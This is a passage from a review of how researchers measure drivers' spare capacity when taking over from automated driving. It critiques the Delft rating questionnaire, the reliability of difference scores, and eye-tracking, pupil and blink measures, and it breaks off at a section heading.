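A second task done before a takeover request mostly doesn't measure the capacity the driver needs afterwards, because a driver who was reading a magazine frees attention by putting it down. The capacity needed then depends on the scene, but while reading, the driver would respond to the second task's light at the same speed whether the next lane was empty or full of lorries. In Fuller's terms, the measurement omits the demand of the takeover and the driver's skill. *When Context Dominates* (2026) found that takeover performance in semi-automated driving depended mainly on the hazard and much less on the mental task beforehand.

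Mental load may not slow the most urgent reactions. Engström, Markkula and colleagues cite an experiment by Mantzke and Keinath in which load slowed people's responses in the detection response task but not their reactions to pedestrians who suddenly appeared. They propose that load impairs only the parts of driving that need deliberate control, and that braking for something looming ahead is largely automatic. Müller and colleagues say their own result contradicts Mantzke and Keinath's. Both results could be right, because the Darmstadt activities occupied eyes and hands as well as thought. If so, a second task should predict choices that need thought, such as whether to change lane, better than it predicts the first press of the brake. Müller and colleagues' paper covers only the time to the first input.

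Absorption in another activity can still matter if it persists after the takeover request. In a Level 3 study, *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, drivers who had been summarising the news took longest to take over and were slower to look back at the road. To measure any lasting absorption, researchers would have to run the detection response task after the driver stops the other activity. Biondi notes that some have done so to study the after-effects of multitasking. This is difficult during a takeover because, with a signal every 3 to 5 s, a 7 s time budget allows only one or two signals. Researchers would have to average over many takeovers and could learn little about any one driver. The driver would also have to press a button while taking hold of the wheel.

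## Measuring spare capacity with rating scales

Drivers' own ratings of capability and demand can reflect the traffic they faced and their skill in dealing with it, which a second task done before the takeover request cannot. For the Delft experiment, Liang and colleagues built the rating questionnaire from older ones, none of which dealt with taking over from automation.

### The parent scales

The oldest of these scales is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s to measure the workload people experience during a task. After the task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings often rise and fall together, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), although Hart and Staveland meant them to capture separate aspects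 of workload.

In the original scoring, people first rate each of the six factors, which gives scores from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the fifteen possible pairs of factors, they choose the one that relates more closely to workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they choose it. Participants in *Relationship between the level of mental fatigue induced by a prolonged cognitive task and the degree of balance disturbance* (2026) did this after a 90-minute mental test. Suppose someone rates temporal demand at 90, mental demand at 80, effort at 60, performance at 40, frustration at 30 and physical demand at 20, and chooses them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. Multiplying each rating by its weight and dividing the total by 15 gives a weighted score of about 71, while the plain average is about 53.

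Many researchers now use the plain average, called Raw TLX, because weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. The two scores often agree closely, but *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that they can differ widely in particular cases. It also cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a single total can hide the factors behind it.

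Pauzié's Driving Activity Load Index, published in 2008, adapts NASA-TLX to driving. It keeps temporal demand, replaces physical demand with visual and auditory demand, and adds questions about stress and interference from other activities. Liang and colleagues cite both questionnaires as the basis for their three questions about mental, visual and temporal demand. They left out effort, frustration and performance. Leaving out performance makes sense, because a demand score that included it would contain part of what they wanted to predict.

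The capability questions come mainly from Lajunen and Summala's 1995 Driver Skill Inventory, in which drivers assess their own perceptual-motor skills, such as controlling the car, and their safety skills, such as driving cautiously. These are general traits, but a takeover study has to measure what a driver could do at one particular moment, so the Delft researchers reworded the questions to refer to a single takeover. They also drew on a questionnaire by Rosenbloom and colleagues about driving under the influence of drugs or alcohol, which is closer to Fuller's idea of a capability that changes with the driver's state.

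### Eight statements after every takeover

Drivers rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The five capability statements all began "When I started to take over car control, I believed".

| Part of the score | Aspect | Statement, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Mental | Taking over here was mentally demanding |
| Demand | Visual | Taking over here was visually demanding |
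| Demand | Temporal | I had little time left to take over |
| Capability | Anticipation | I anticipated what would happen next |
| Capability | Reaction | I responded promptly to the request |
| Capability | Speed | I could adjust my speed effectively |
| Capability | Lane change | I could change lanes fluently |
| Capability | Safe distance | I could keep enough distance from the cars around me |

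The capability statements follow the steps of the takeover in the experiment, in which drivers had to steer around two crashed vehicles. The statements appeared in random order, and the questionnaire also included questions about situation awareness and how well the takeover had gone.

The perceived spare capacity score is the average of the five capability ratings minus the average of the three demand ratings. Suppose a driver gives 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3 for capability and 4, 3 and 5 for demand. The capability average is 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0, the demand average is 12 ÷ 3 = 4.0, and the score is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0, on a scale from −4 to +4.

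The statements don't quite match the team's later definition of spare capacity. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) defines capability as the mental and physical resources drivers believe they have available, and demand as the amount of those resources they believe the task requires. But the capability statements are all about whether the driver could do particular things, rather than about resources, and whether a driver could do them also depends on how difficult they were at the time.

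### How the ratings responded to traffic and workload

The experiment varied traffic density (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and the difficulty of the n-back task (n = 0, 1 or 2), both of which should affect spare capacity. As traffic became denser and the n-back task harder, drivers generally rated demand higher and capability lower. The F statistic, which compares the variation that the conditions explain with the variation they don't, was 41.24 for demand and 53.34 for capability, values that would almost never arise by chance.

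With 497 takeovers, even a modest effect produces a large F. The F values here correspond to about 14% of the variation in the demand ratings and 18% in the capability ratings. Liang and colleagues later predicted perceived spare capacity itself from traffic density and n-back level alone, and also explained 18% of the variation.

Traffic density affected the predicted score much more than the n-back task did. The hardest n-back level lowered the score by only about 0.4 points compared with the easiest, on a scale that spans 8 points. This fits the idea that drivers free much of their attention when they drop the n-back task, which the researchers had told them to do immediately.

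The effect of traffic on rated capability is hard to reconcile with Fuller's model, which treats traffic as part of demand. More cars on the road don't make a driver less able, yet the F statistic was, if anything, larger for capability than for demand. The wording probably explains this, since four of the five capability statements refer to what the driver could do "in this situation". A driver who disagrees that they could change lanes fluently may be describing the traffic rather than their own ability. If so, subtracting demand from capability counts the traffic twice.

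The statement about keeping enough distance from surrounding cars almost guarantees that traffic will have some effect on the ratings. In a third of the scenarios, the only other vehicles on the road were the two that had crashed, so drivers could easily agree with the statement whatever their ability.

Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers perceive demand and capability correctly. Their results support only the weaker claim that the ratings change in the expected direction when a takeover becomes harder. The researchers would have needed a separate measure of true demand and capability to show that drivers' perceptions were correct. Answers to a single question about how hard the takeover was would probably have changed with traffic and the n-back task in the same way.

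### What the subtraction assumes

Averaging gives the statements within each set equal weight, but each statement in the smaller set has more effect on the final score. One extra point on time pressure lowers the score by a third of a point, while one point less on changing lanes lowers it by a fifth. Nothing in Fuller's theory implies this difference.

Weighting the demand ratings as in the original NASA-TLX could change the result considerably. The three aspects of demand form three pairs, and the driver chooses the aspect in each pair that contributed more to workload. Suppose the driver who rated mental, visual and temporal demand 4, 3 and 5 chooses temporal demand twice and mental demand once. Weighted demand is then (4 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 5 × 2) ÷ 3, or about 4.7, and the driver's spare capacity falls from −1.0 to about −1.7.

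Averaging also lets high ratings offset a low one. A driver who gives 1 for changing lanes and 5 for the other four abilities has an average capability of 4.2, although every takeover in the experiment required a lane change. For a manoeuvre that needs all five abilities, the lowest rating might be a better guide than the average.

Subtracting demand from capability also assumes that a point of demand is worth the same as a point of capability. Suppose driver A rates capability at 4.5 and demand at 4.0, while driver B rates them at 3.0 and 2.0. B has more spare capacity, 1.0 against 0.5. If a point of demand were worth only half a point of capability, A would have 2.5 and B 2.0, and the order would reverse. The questionnaire can't show which order is right, because the ratings depend on how the statements are worded. If the researchers had written "extremely demanding" instead of "demanding",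 drivers would probably have agreed less, and their calculated spare capacity would have been higher.

Researchers can avoid this assumption by entering the two ratings into a statistical model separately and estimating the weight of each from the data. One model of takeover time in Liang's thesis used capability, demand and the difference between them, along with eye-tracking measures. The capability rating had the highest importance, at 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the difference and 0.11 for demand. This suggests that capability and demand do not count equally. But the difference can be calculated from the other two ratings, so a model can use one of the three in place of another, and the exact importance figures don't mean much.

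The time pressure statement is a problem for a car that adapts the time budget to the driver's score. Every driver in the experiment had 7 s, so differences in their answers reflect how short that time felt. If a car gave drivers with low scores more time, they would feel less time pressure and their scores would rise. Engineers would have to leave this statement out or estimate how the driver would have answered with a standard time budget.

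### Rating a takeover once it is over

The capability statements are about what drivers believed when they started to take over, but drivers answered them only after they had steered around the crashed vehicles, returned to the right-hand lane, handed control back to the car and ridden along for another 30 s. By then they knew how the takeover had gone, and their memory of how capable they had felt may have shifted to match. For example, a driver who swerved may remember having felt overwhelmed even if they had felt capable at the start.

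Participants also complete NASA-TLX after a task, which suits its questions because people can judge a whole task fairly only once it is over. For the Delft questionnaire, however, they must recall what they believed at one moment and ignore everything that has happened since. Its statement about responding promptly also describes the takeover itself, which makes it awkward to use for predicting takeover time.

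Drivers may also overrate their own ability. Few of the 57 participants called themselves inexperienced, although they had driven an average of only about 5,800 km in the previous year, according to Liang's thesis. After the last of the nine takeovers, they rated their takeover skill on a separate set of 16 statements adapted from the Driver Skill Inventory. The average was 3.73 out of 5, and nobody scored below 2.56. These figures don't prove that drivers overrated themselves, since someone with decades of experience may drive little and the takeovers may have been manageable.

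Comparisons between drivers may not be valid, because some probably overrate their capability more than others. Liang and colleagues found that 13 driver characteristics, such as age, annual distance driven and attitude to risk, explained 20% of the variation in perceived spare capacity, slightly more than traffic density and the n-back task did. Together, they all explained 39%. An anxious takeover style and trust in the automation both influenced the prediction more than the n-back task.

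Anxious drivers may really have less spare capacity, or they may only rate themselves lower. Liang and colleagues suggest that stress leads drivers to overestimate demand or underestimate their own capability, which would make their scores too low. They suggest that drivers who trust the car a great deal make the opposite errors. The study can't separate real differences in capacity from differences in self-rating, partly because drivers also reported their own anxiety, by rating statements such as one about feeling nervous when taking over, so it is to some extent using one self-rating to predict another.

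The 20% may also just reflect each driver's usual rating level. The researchers split the takeovers at random into training and test data, so the model was probably tested on drivers who were also in the training data, and thirteen characteristics are almost enough to identify one person among 57.

Researchers could subtract each driver's average score over the nine takeovers from their score for a given takeover to see whether it left them with more or less capacity than usual. However, this would also remove real differences in ability between drivers, which a car must take into account to give more time to those who need it.

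### Whether the score is reliable

Researchers usually check a new questionnaire by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, and by using factor analysis to see which answers vary together. Factor analysis would show whether the eight ratings form two groups, demand and capability, or a single one.

Liang and colleagues report neither for these eight statements in the two papers that print them. They give an alpha of 0.75 for their three questions about trust in the automation, but none for demand or capability. They acknowledge that the small number of participants makes the questionnaire hard to validate, and Liang notes in a thesis that the adapted scales may need further validation. Evidence that NASA-TLX or the Driver Skill Inventory works well does not automatically apply to reworded versions of a few of their questions.

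For a set of k questions with similar variances and an average correlation of m between them,

alpha = k × m / (1 + (k − 1) × m)

If the average correlation between statements were 0.5, alpha would be 0.75 for the three demand statements and 0.83 for the five capability statements. A low alpha for demand wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because its three aspects don't have to be correlated. A driver may feel short of time on an empty road that is easy to take in at a glance.

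Even if both averages are reliable, the difference between them may not be. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than random error. Suppose the demand and capability averages each have a variance of 1, and call the correlation between them r. The total variance of the difference is 2 − 2r. If the random errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the part that reflects real differences is the sum of the two reliabilities minus 2r. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

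reliability of the difference = (average reliability − r) / (1 − r)

The table below shows how the result depends on r if both averages have a reliability of 0.8. Its last column shows how closely the difference would follow the demand rating alone.

| Correlation between demand and capability | Reliability of the difference | Correlation of the difference with demand |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
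| 0 | 0.80 | −0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.89 | −0.95 |

Psychologists often distrust difference scores because, when two ratings rise and fall together, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share and leaves the measurement errors of both. Demand and capability ratings probably move in opposite directions, since drivers who find a takeover demanding tend to feel less capable, so the Delft score may well be quite reliable.

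A strong negative correlation raises a different doubt, because the score then adds little to the demand rating. Apart from chance, two ratings with a reliability of 0.8 can't have a correlation stronger than −0.8, and at that value they measure the same thing in opposite directions. In the simplest case, the capability rating is always 6 minus the demand rating. A driver who rates demand at 4 then rates capability at 2 and scores −2. The score is always 6 minus twice the demand rating, so it would only measure how easy the takeover felt.

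The score could still be useful, because Liang and colleagues describe spare capacity as the inverse of how difficult a driver finds a scenario, and eight questions should measure this more precisely than one. But the researchers could no longer claim to have measured two separate things and found the margin between them. For example, the score couldn't show whether a driver was struggling because of heavy traffic or tiredness.

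The formula also assumes that errors in the two ratings are unrelated. But a driver who is pleased with a smooth takeover may rate capability too high and demand too low. These errors add up in the difference and make the score look more reliable than it is. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they read, which raises both ratings. Subtraction largely cancels this tendency, so the difference has an advantage over either rating alone.

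The two papers don't report the correlation between demand and capability, but when Liang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by both ratings, they found none in which both were low. They suggest that drivers who find a takeover easy also feel capable. However, some drivers rated both demand and capability very high, so the two ratings are not perfect opposites.

*Data underlying the research on driver takeover responses in conditionally automated driving* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) publishes the team's ratings, so other researchers could now calculate the missing figures. They could also separate differences between drivers from changes in the same driver over nine takeovers. The score may be reliable for one and not the other, and a car that adapts to its driver from one takeover to the next needs a score that reliably tracks changes in the same driver.

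## Measuring spare capacity from where drivers look

Drivers give their ratings from memory after a takeover, but researchers can record eye movements from the moment the request sounds, without asking the driver anything. In the Delft experiment, the drivers who filled in the questionnaire also wore eye-tracking glasses, and Liang and colleagues used the recordings to calculate a second set of spare capacity measures, which they call objective. The recordings are objective, but researchers still have to decide whether a long look in the mirror means that a driver has little attention to spare or plenty.

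### From eye cameras to areas of interest

The glasses have two infrared cameras that film the eyes at 200 frames a second and a third camera that films the scene ahead at 30 frames a second. Software estimates which point in the scene the wearer is looking at and records each estimate as a position in pixels with a time.

Eyes move in jumps, called saccades, and rest on one spot between them, in what are called fixations. People take in little detail during a saccade, so most measures count only fixations. Liang and colleagues classed gaze as a fixation whenever it moved more slowly than 900 pixels per second, or 4.5 pixels between consecutive recordings of eye position. A much lower threshold would split one long look into several short ones, and a much higher one would merge separate looks. The scene camera moves with the head, so when a driver turns their head while watching the mirror,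 software could mistake the resulting movement in the picture for a saccade.

The last step is to assign each fixation to an area of interest. To measure spare capacity, Liang and colleagues used three areas: the road ahead, the warning text together with the takeover button, and the two side mirrors.

Dashboard cameras can track gaze without glasses, but they may lose track of the eyes when the driver looks down. *Using pupillometry and gaze-based metrics for understanding drivers' mental workload* (Radhakrishnan, Louw and colleagues, 2023) had no eye data for drivers using a touchscreen near the gearshift until they looked up at the takeover request. Eye-tracking glasses record throughout, but the Delft researchers could recruit only people who could drive without their own spectacles.

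### Twelve measures from three areas

For each of the three areas, Liang and colleagues calculated four quantities: the time from the request to the first fixation, the total fixation time, the number of fixations, and their mean length. Suppose the magazine reader looks at the warning 0.8 s after the request, then at the road, the left mirror, the road, the mirror and the road again, and finishes changing lane after 5 s. The twelve measures might be as follows.

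| Quantity | Road ahead | Warning text and takeover button | Side mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Total fixation time | 2.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Number of fixations | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean fixation length | 0.8 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |

The mean fixation length is the total time divided by the number of fixations, so three of the twelve measures add no information. A driver who never looks in the mirrors also has no mean fixation length or time to first fixation for them, and researchers have to decide how to treat that driver's data. This probably matters most on the empty roads, where drivers had the least reason to check the mirrors.

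Each quantity is plausibly connected with spare capacity. Drivers with attention to spare may find the warning and the road sooner, and those struggling to understand a scene may need longer or more frequent looks. But the definitions don't specify whether higher or lower values indicate more capacity. Liang and colleagues inferred from their results that more mirror checks are evidence of low capacity, because the drivers who made them also tended to steer harder and to rate their own capacity lower. If the drivers who steered harder had checked their mirrors less, the researchers could just as easily have described few checks as evidence of low capacity.

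### The two time windows

The twelve gaze measures of spare capacity cover the period from the request to the end of the lane change. The same paper has 13 gaze measures of situation awareness, which cover the 30 s before the request and include the number of fixations on the road, the mirrors and the dashboard, the length of fixations, and the number and speed of saccades. A look in the side mirror therefore counts towards situation awareness if it comes a second before the request and towards spare capacity if it comes a few seconds after. When the two sets predict different things, the reason may be their timing more than any difference between the two concepts.

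The later window also overlaps with the behaviour the researchers want to predict. If the magazine reader first turns the wheel after 3 s, a mirror check at 3.5 s can't have influenced how soon they did so. Slow drivers also have longer windows in which to collect fixations. A driver who looks in the mirrors 16% of the time accumulates 0.8 s of mirror time in a 5 s takeover and 1.1 s in a 7 s one. Dividing the total times by the length of the window would remove this effect. The paper's overview abbreviates the total times as if they were percentages, but its definitions give them in seconds.

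Liang and colleagues used the time to the first fixation on the road both as one of their twelve signs of spare capacity and as one of the three reaction times they set out to predict. They presumably left it out of the inputs when predicting it, because that model's errors were too large for it to have been included.

This measure depends on the warning as well as on the driver. In the simulator experiment reported in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, drivers took about 2 s to look at the road after an alert, but most took 0.5 s or less when the car had asked them 30 s before the takeover to watch the road. Every driver in Delft received the same warning, so the measure can still distinguish between them, but a value of 1.3 s would mean something different in a car that gives an early alert.

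Researchers measure eye movements over different time windows. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time in L3 automated vehicles* (2026) averages the eye data from the 5 s before the request and takes fixation length as a sign of how well drivers can understand and extract key information. Liang and colleagues instead use the length of fixations on each area after the request as a sign of spare capacity.

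### Pupil size

Pupils widen during mental effort. Kahneman, who proposed the limited pool of attention, first demonstrated this with Beatty in the 1960s, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021). Pupil size seems to follow the brain's arousal system, which also helps to control attention. The widening is small, generally 11% of the normal diameter or less in the research that Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite.

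Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, measured pupil diameter in 38 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at Level 2 for about two minutes at a time while the drivers watched the road. In one of two drives, they also did a spoken 2-back task. Their average pupil diameter was 3.83 mm without the task and 4.12 mm with it. The researchers estimate that about 90% of drivers would show a similar rise. Only three of the 38 had slightly smaller pupils during the task.

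Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied the takeover itself, also in Leeds. Of the 26 drivers whose data they could use, half watched the road while the car drove and half searched for arrows on the touchscreen. Drivers took over either on a clear road or with another car 0.5 or 1.5 s ahead. Among those who watched the road, pupils were wider between the request and the takeover than in the 10 s before the request, and they were still wide in the 10 s after the takeover. Pupils during the takeover were also wider with a car 0.5 s ahead than with no car, and drivers rated their workload higher in that condition too.

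The drivers who had been searching for arrows did not have significantly wider pupils during the takeover than those who had been watching the road. The n-back task likewise affected the Delft ratings much less than traffic did. But the Leeds experiment had only 13 drivers in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Light affects pupil size more than mental effort does. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes a simulator experiment by Konstantopoulos and colleagues in which drivers had larger pupils at night than by day, and lighting affected pupil size more than workload did. Goodridge and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the simulated daylight constant, but the light in a real car changes as it passes through tunnels, under bridges and into low sun. Bosurgi, Pellegrino and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Road Geometry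 and Driving Automation on Pupil Diameter*, warn that road shape and the change in who is driving may affect pupils at the same time.

The takeover request itself can widen drivers' pupils. Pupils widen slightly within about a second of a sudden sound, and they also widen when the eyes shift focus from near to far. A driver who hears a tone and looks up from a magazine to the road would therefore have wider pupils even if the takeover took no effort. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared pupils before and after the request only for drivers who were already watching the road, which largely removes the effect of refocusing but not the effect of the sound.

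Researchers usually compare each driver's pupils with that driver's own baseline, because pupil size varies from person to person and shrinks with age. But Goodridge and colleagues found that the wider a driver's pupils were at baseline, just before the request, the less they widened after it. Some of this is a statistical effect, because an unusually wide pupil tends to shrink anyway, but most of the relationship remained after they corrected for that. A small response might therefore mean that the takeover was easy or that the driver was already working hard.

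The same experiment suggests that pupils may stop responding to danger when a driver is busy. Without the 2-back task, pupils during the takeover were 0.07 mm wider on average when a car ahead braked sharply than when there was no danger. With the task, they averaged about 4.14 mm whether there was danger or not. Pupils open much wider than this in the dark, so they had not reached their physical limit. Perhaps the drivers were already making as much effort as they could. If so, the measure would be least informative for drivers with the least spare capacity. The size of the response also did not reliably predict how quickly drivers reacted.

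Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, got a different result in a Level 3 simulator. Their 42 drivers each received 21 takeover requests. Before the requests, they did memory tasks, counted backwards from 3,000, worked out directions from a spoken description, or did nothing. After each takeover, they rated their workload on NASA-TLX. The researchers averaged the eye data over the 120 s before each request. Pupil area did not change with rated workload but was larger during the directions task than with no task, even after allowing for the ratings.

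The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because Goodridge and colleagues compared people with and without a task, while Wang and colleagues also tested whether pupil size tracks how hard people find a task. Pupil size is probably a better measure of whether a driver is doing a mental task than of how much capacity the task leaves.

### Blinks

People tend to blink less when they are looking hard at something, since each blink interrupts their view. Mental work that doesn't involve the eyes can make them blink more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite research in which a visual task reduced blinking and an n-back task increased it, so they left blinks out of their analysis.

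The type of task does not explain every result. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) describes an experiment on highly automated driving by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers generally blinked less when their workload was high. The workload came from critical incidents on the road and from a game of Twenty Questions, which is entirely verbal. Drivers also had good reason to keep their eyes open during an incident. A driver reading a magazine presumably blinks less than one listening to a podcast, but mostly because of the reading itself. A car that treated infrequent blinking as a sign of low spare capacity would also classify a driver who was watching the road attentively as short of capacity.

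### How widely drivers look around

Gaze dispersion is the spread of the directions in which a driver looks, usually measured as the standard deviation of the horizontal gaze angle. A driver who looks straight ahead half the time and 20 degrees to the left the other half has a dispersion of 10 degrees. When people do a mental task while driving by hand, their gaze tends to narrow. They spend a larger share of the time looking at the centre of the road, take longer looks at it, and check the mirrors and speedometer slightly less often, according to *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms*, a 2016 review. The usual explanation is that the task uses up attention that drivers need to scan their surroundings.

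In an early Level 2 experiment with 60 drivers, Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, found that horizontal gaze dispersion was 8.35 degrees when the car was driving and 6.92 degrees when the drivers were. People who aren't steering have less need to watch the lane and can look at the scenery, so their wider gaze doesn't show that they have more spare capacity.

Louw and Merat also changed what drivers could see during the automated drives. After about 30 s, a grey screen covered the simulated road for 90 s, partly for one group and completely for another. A third group had the full screen with quiz questions displayed on it, and a fourth kept a clear view. Drivers with the full screen and no quiz moved their eyes up and down the most, apparently because they kept looking between the hidden road and the dashboard. Those answering the questions had a narrower horizontal gaze than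 those with a clear view. When the screen cleared and an alert sounded, the researchers found no differences between the four groups in the next 3 s.

Gaze during automation thus depends heavily on what there is to look at. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* treats widely spread gaze and a large share of time looking at the road as signs of good situation awareness when the car is driving. But the drivers facing the blank screen looked around widely even though they could not have known what the traffic was doing. The share of gaze on the road is also ambiguous, since a driver staring straight ahead may be monitoring the traffic or thinking about something else. A low share in a Level 3 car may only mean that the driver is reading, which the system allows.

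The number of eye movements seems to change with mental load too. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who rated their workload higher made more fixations and saccades before the request, and the angle between successive saccades was smaller. The paper reports that fixations rose by 1.02% and saccades by 1.03% for each point on a 21-point workload scale. These figures are almost certainly multipliers, meaning rises of 2% and 3%, because the reported margins of error fit the test statistics only on that reading. A driver who rated workload ten points higher would then make about 22% more fixations. However, Wang and colleagues list an earlier study in which fixations became less frequent under load.

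### Overload or care

In the Delft work, Liang and colleagues interpret more frequent and longer looks at the side mirrors as a sign of less spare capacity. This is surprising, because a mental task makes drivers check the mirrors less often when they drive by hand. Both findings could be right if they concern different sources of load. A phone call takes up attention without giving the driver a reason to look in the mirrors, whereas dense traffic takes up attention because the driver has to check the mirrors before changing lane.

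In Fuller's terms, frequent mirror checks may therefore measure the demand of the scene. They don't measure the driver's capability to meet it, so they can't give the margin between the two. An experienced driver and a struggling one might both look in the mirror for 2 s because there are 20 vehicles per kilometre on the road. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* (Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. In the study, 685 people drove in a simulator with and without an n-back task. NASA-TLX ratings distinguished the two conditions with an accuracy of up to 0.81, while gaze measures were best at distinguishing one stage of the drive from another.

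Even in identical traffic, a long mirror check can come from a driver who can't work out whether the gap is big enough or from one who wants to be sure. The Delft results suggest that few checks are not always a good sign. Liang and colleagues describe the drivers who were most satisfied with their takeovers as checking the mirrors superficially, and these drivers also tended to accept more risk. Pupil size is ambiguous in the same way. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* links longer time budgets to higher cognitive load, as measured by the pupils, and attributes this to drivers observing the road more carefully when they had more time.

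The order of events might help to distinguish careful drivers from overloaded ones. A careful driver would probably check the mirror before starting to steer, while an overloaded one might steer first and then look, or keep returning to the mirror during the manoeuvre. The twelve Delft measures can't show this order because they add together all the looks up to the end of the lane change. The published data might show it if they include the time of each fixation.

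Drivers don't always notice what they look at. In *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020), 13 people made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, driving an ordinary car manually while cameras tracked their eyes and the other road users. After each turn they parked and tried to pick out pictures of road users they had encountered from pictures of others. They recognised only 40% of the relevant road users they had looked at directly. They also recognised 18% of those that had never come within 10 degrees of where they were looking, presumably through peripheral vision.

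Neither figure is precise, because the test came about a minute after each turn and drivers must have forgotten some of the people and vehicles they had noticed. They also picked 7% of the decoys, which suggests that a few of their correct answers were guesses. Still, gaze data only raised the accuracy of predicting which road users a driver would recognise from 70.7% to 72.8%. The number of fixations on a mirror is at best a rough guide to what the driver learned from it, and so to how much of the takeover work the driver had completed.

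### Load without a change in gaze

A driver's attention can also be overloaded while they are looking in the right place. In *Cognitive Load During Automation Affects Gaze Behaviours and Transitions to Manual Steering Control*, Wilkie, Mole and colleagues (2019) tested this by controlling where people looked. Twenty students and staff at the University of Leeds steered round a simulated bend in many short trials. In each trial, the car drove itself for 10 s and drifted 2.5 m towards the outer edge of the road. After two warning tones, the driver took over and had 10 s to steer back to the centre.

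In some trials, drivers also listened to a stream of letters and pressed a button when they heard certain ones. In one version they had to count the targets, and in the other they had to remember the letter two places earlier. Neither required them to look at anything. In half the trials they could look wherever they liked, and in the other half they had to keep their eyes on a marker that moved along the path ahead.

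The listening task made steering worse. Drivers still turned the wheel back towards the centre, but not far enough, and the car stayed closer to the outer edge. The task accounted for about three quarters of the variation in steering error that differences between drivers did not explain. Its effect was practically the same whether drivers could look around or had to watch the marker.

When drivers could look freely, the listening task narrowed their gaze, as in studies of ordinary driving, but they did not look closer to the centre of the road. They also made more saccades within this smaller range, much as Wang and colleagues later found. The narrower gaze is unlikely to explain the poor steering, because steering suffered just as much in the trials with the marker, when the listening task could not change where drivers looked. From the free-gaze trials alone, researchers could have concluded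 that drivers steered badly because they had stopped looking around.

For the twelve Delft measures, this means two drivers could have nearly the same fixations on the same areas but very different amounts of attention left for steering. Pupil size might distinguish between them, because it can change while the eyes stay still. The mental load in Leeds also continued while drivers steered, whereas the Delft drivers were told to drop the n-back task immediately. Gaze may therefore be a better guide to capacity in drivers who stop the other task than in those who keep thinking about it.

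Drivers with the listening task turned the wheel less and more smoothly than drivers without it, which Wilkie and colleagues attribute to a failure to correct the car's position. Researchers who counted small steering movements as a sign of a good takeover, as the Delft team does with the maximum steering angle, would have rated the drivers with the task as better.

The experiment does not show that narrowed gaze is harmless. Its drivers were on an empty bend, where they needed little information beyond the path ahead, and they had 2 s of warning with their hands already on the wheel. In a takeover on a motorway, a driver whose gaze narrows may not see a lorry coming up in the next lane. Mental load could then both weaken the driver's steering and keep them from noticing the hazard, but only the second effect would show up in mirror fixations.

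## How well spare capacity predicts the driver's response

Nearly all the direct evidence on how well capability minus demand predicts the driver's response comes from the Delft experiment, which Liang and colleagues have analysed in several papers. In one analysis, drivers' ratings explain 96% of the variation in average takeover time between groups of takeovers. In another analysis of the same takeovers, they explain 13% of the variation in individual takeover times, which are what a car would have to predict.

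### The experiment behind the three papers

The 57 drivers, aged 18 to 81, sat in a stationary simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. After ten minutes of practice, each driver took over nine times, once for each combination of traffic density (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and n-back level (0, 1 or 2). At level 0 there was nothing to remember. The researchers varied the order between drivers so that no combination always came early or late.

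Each time, the car drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while the driver did the n-back task. After 30 to 60 s, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" at the top left of the windscreen. Two crashed vehicles blocked the lane 7 s (about 194 m) ahead. The driver had to stop the task, press a button to switch to manual control, pull out to the left, pass the crash, return to the right-hand lane and hand control back to the car. The researchers timed the takeover using the usual thresholds for steering and braking. They also counted pressing the accelerator by more than 10% as a takeover, because a driver might speed up to get past a car in the next lane before pulling out.

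Liang and colleagues started with 513 takeovers, nine by each of 57 drivers. They discarded 15 in which the driver took over before the request and one in which the driver forgot the button, which left 497 for their 2024 paper. Their 2025 paper on takeover time uses 479 of these, leaving out 18 by two drivers with incomplete questionnaires. The paper on takeover quality uses 466, leaving out 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. The three papers therefore describe almost the same takeovers by almost the same people, so none of them counts as a replication of another. *When Context Dominates* cites the Delft link between low spare capacity and slow takeovers, but that citation doesn't count as a replication either.

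The researchers describe their scenarios as structured and not time-critical, and suggest the results apply best to routine or moderately urgent takeovers. Every takeover also had the same cause and the same solution, so drivers must soon have known what to expect.

### Takeover time in group averages

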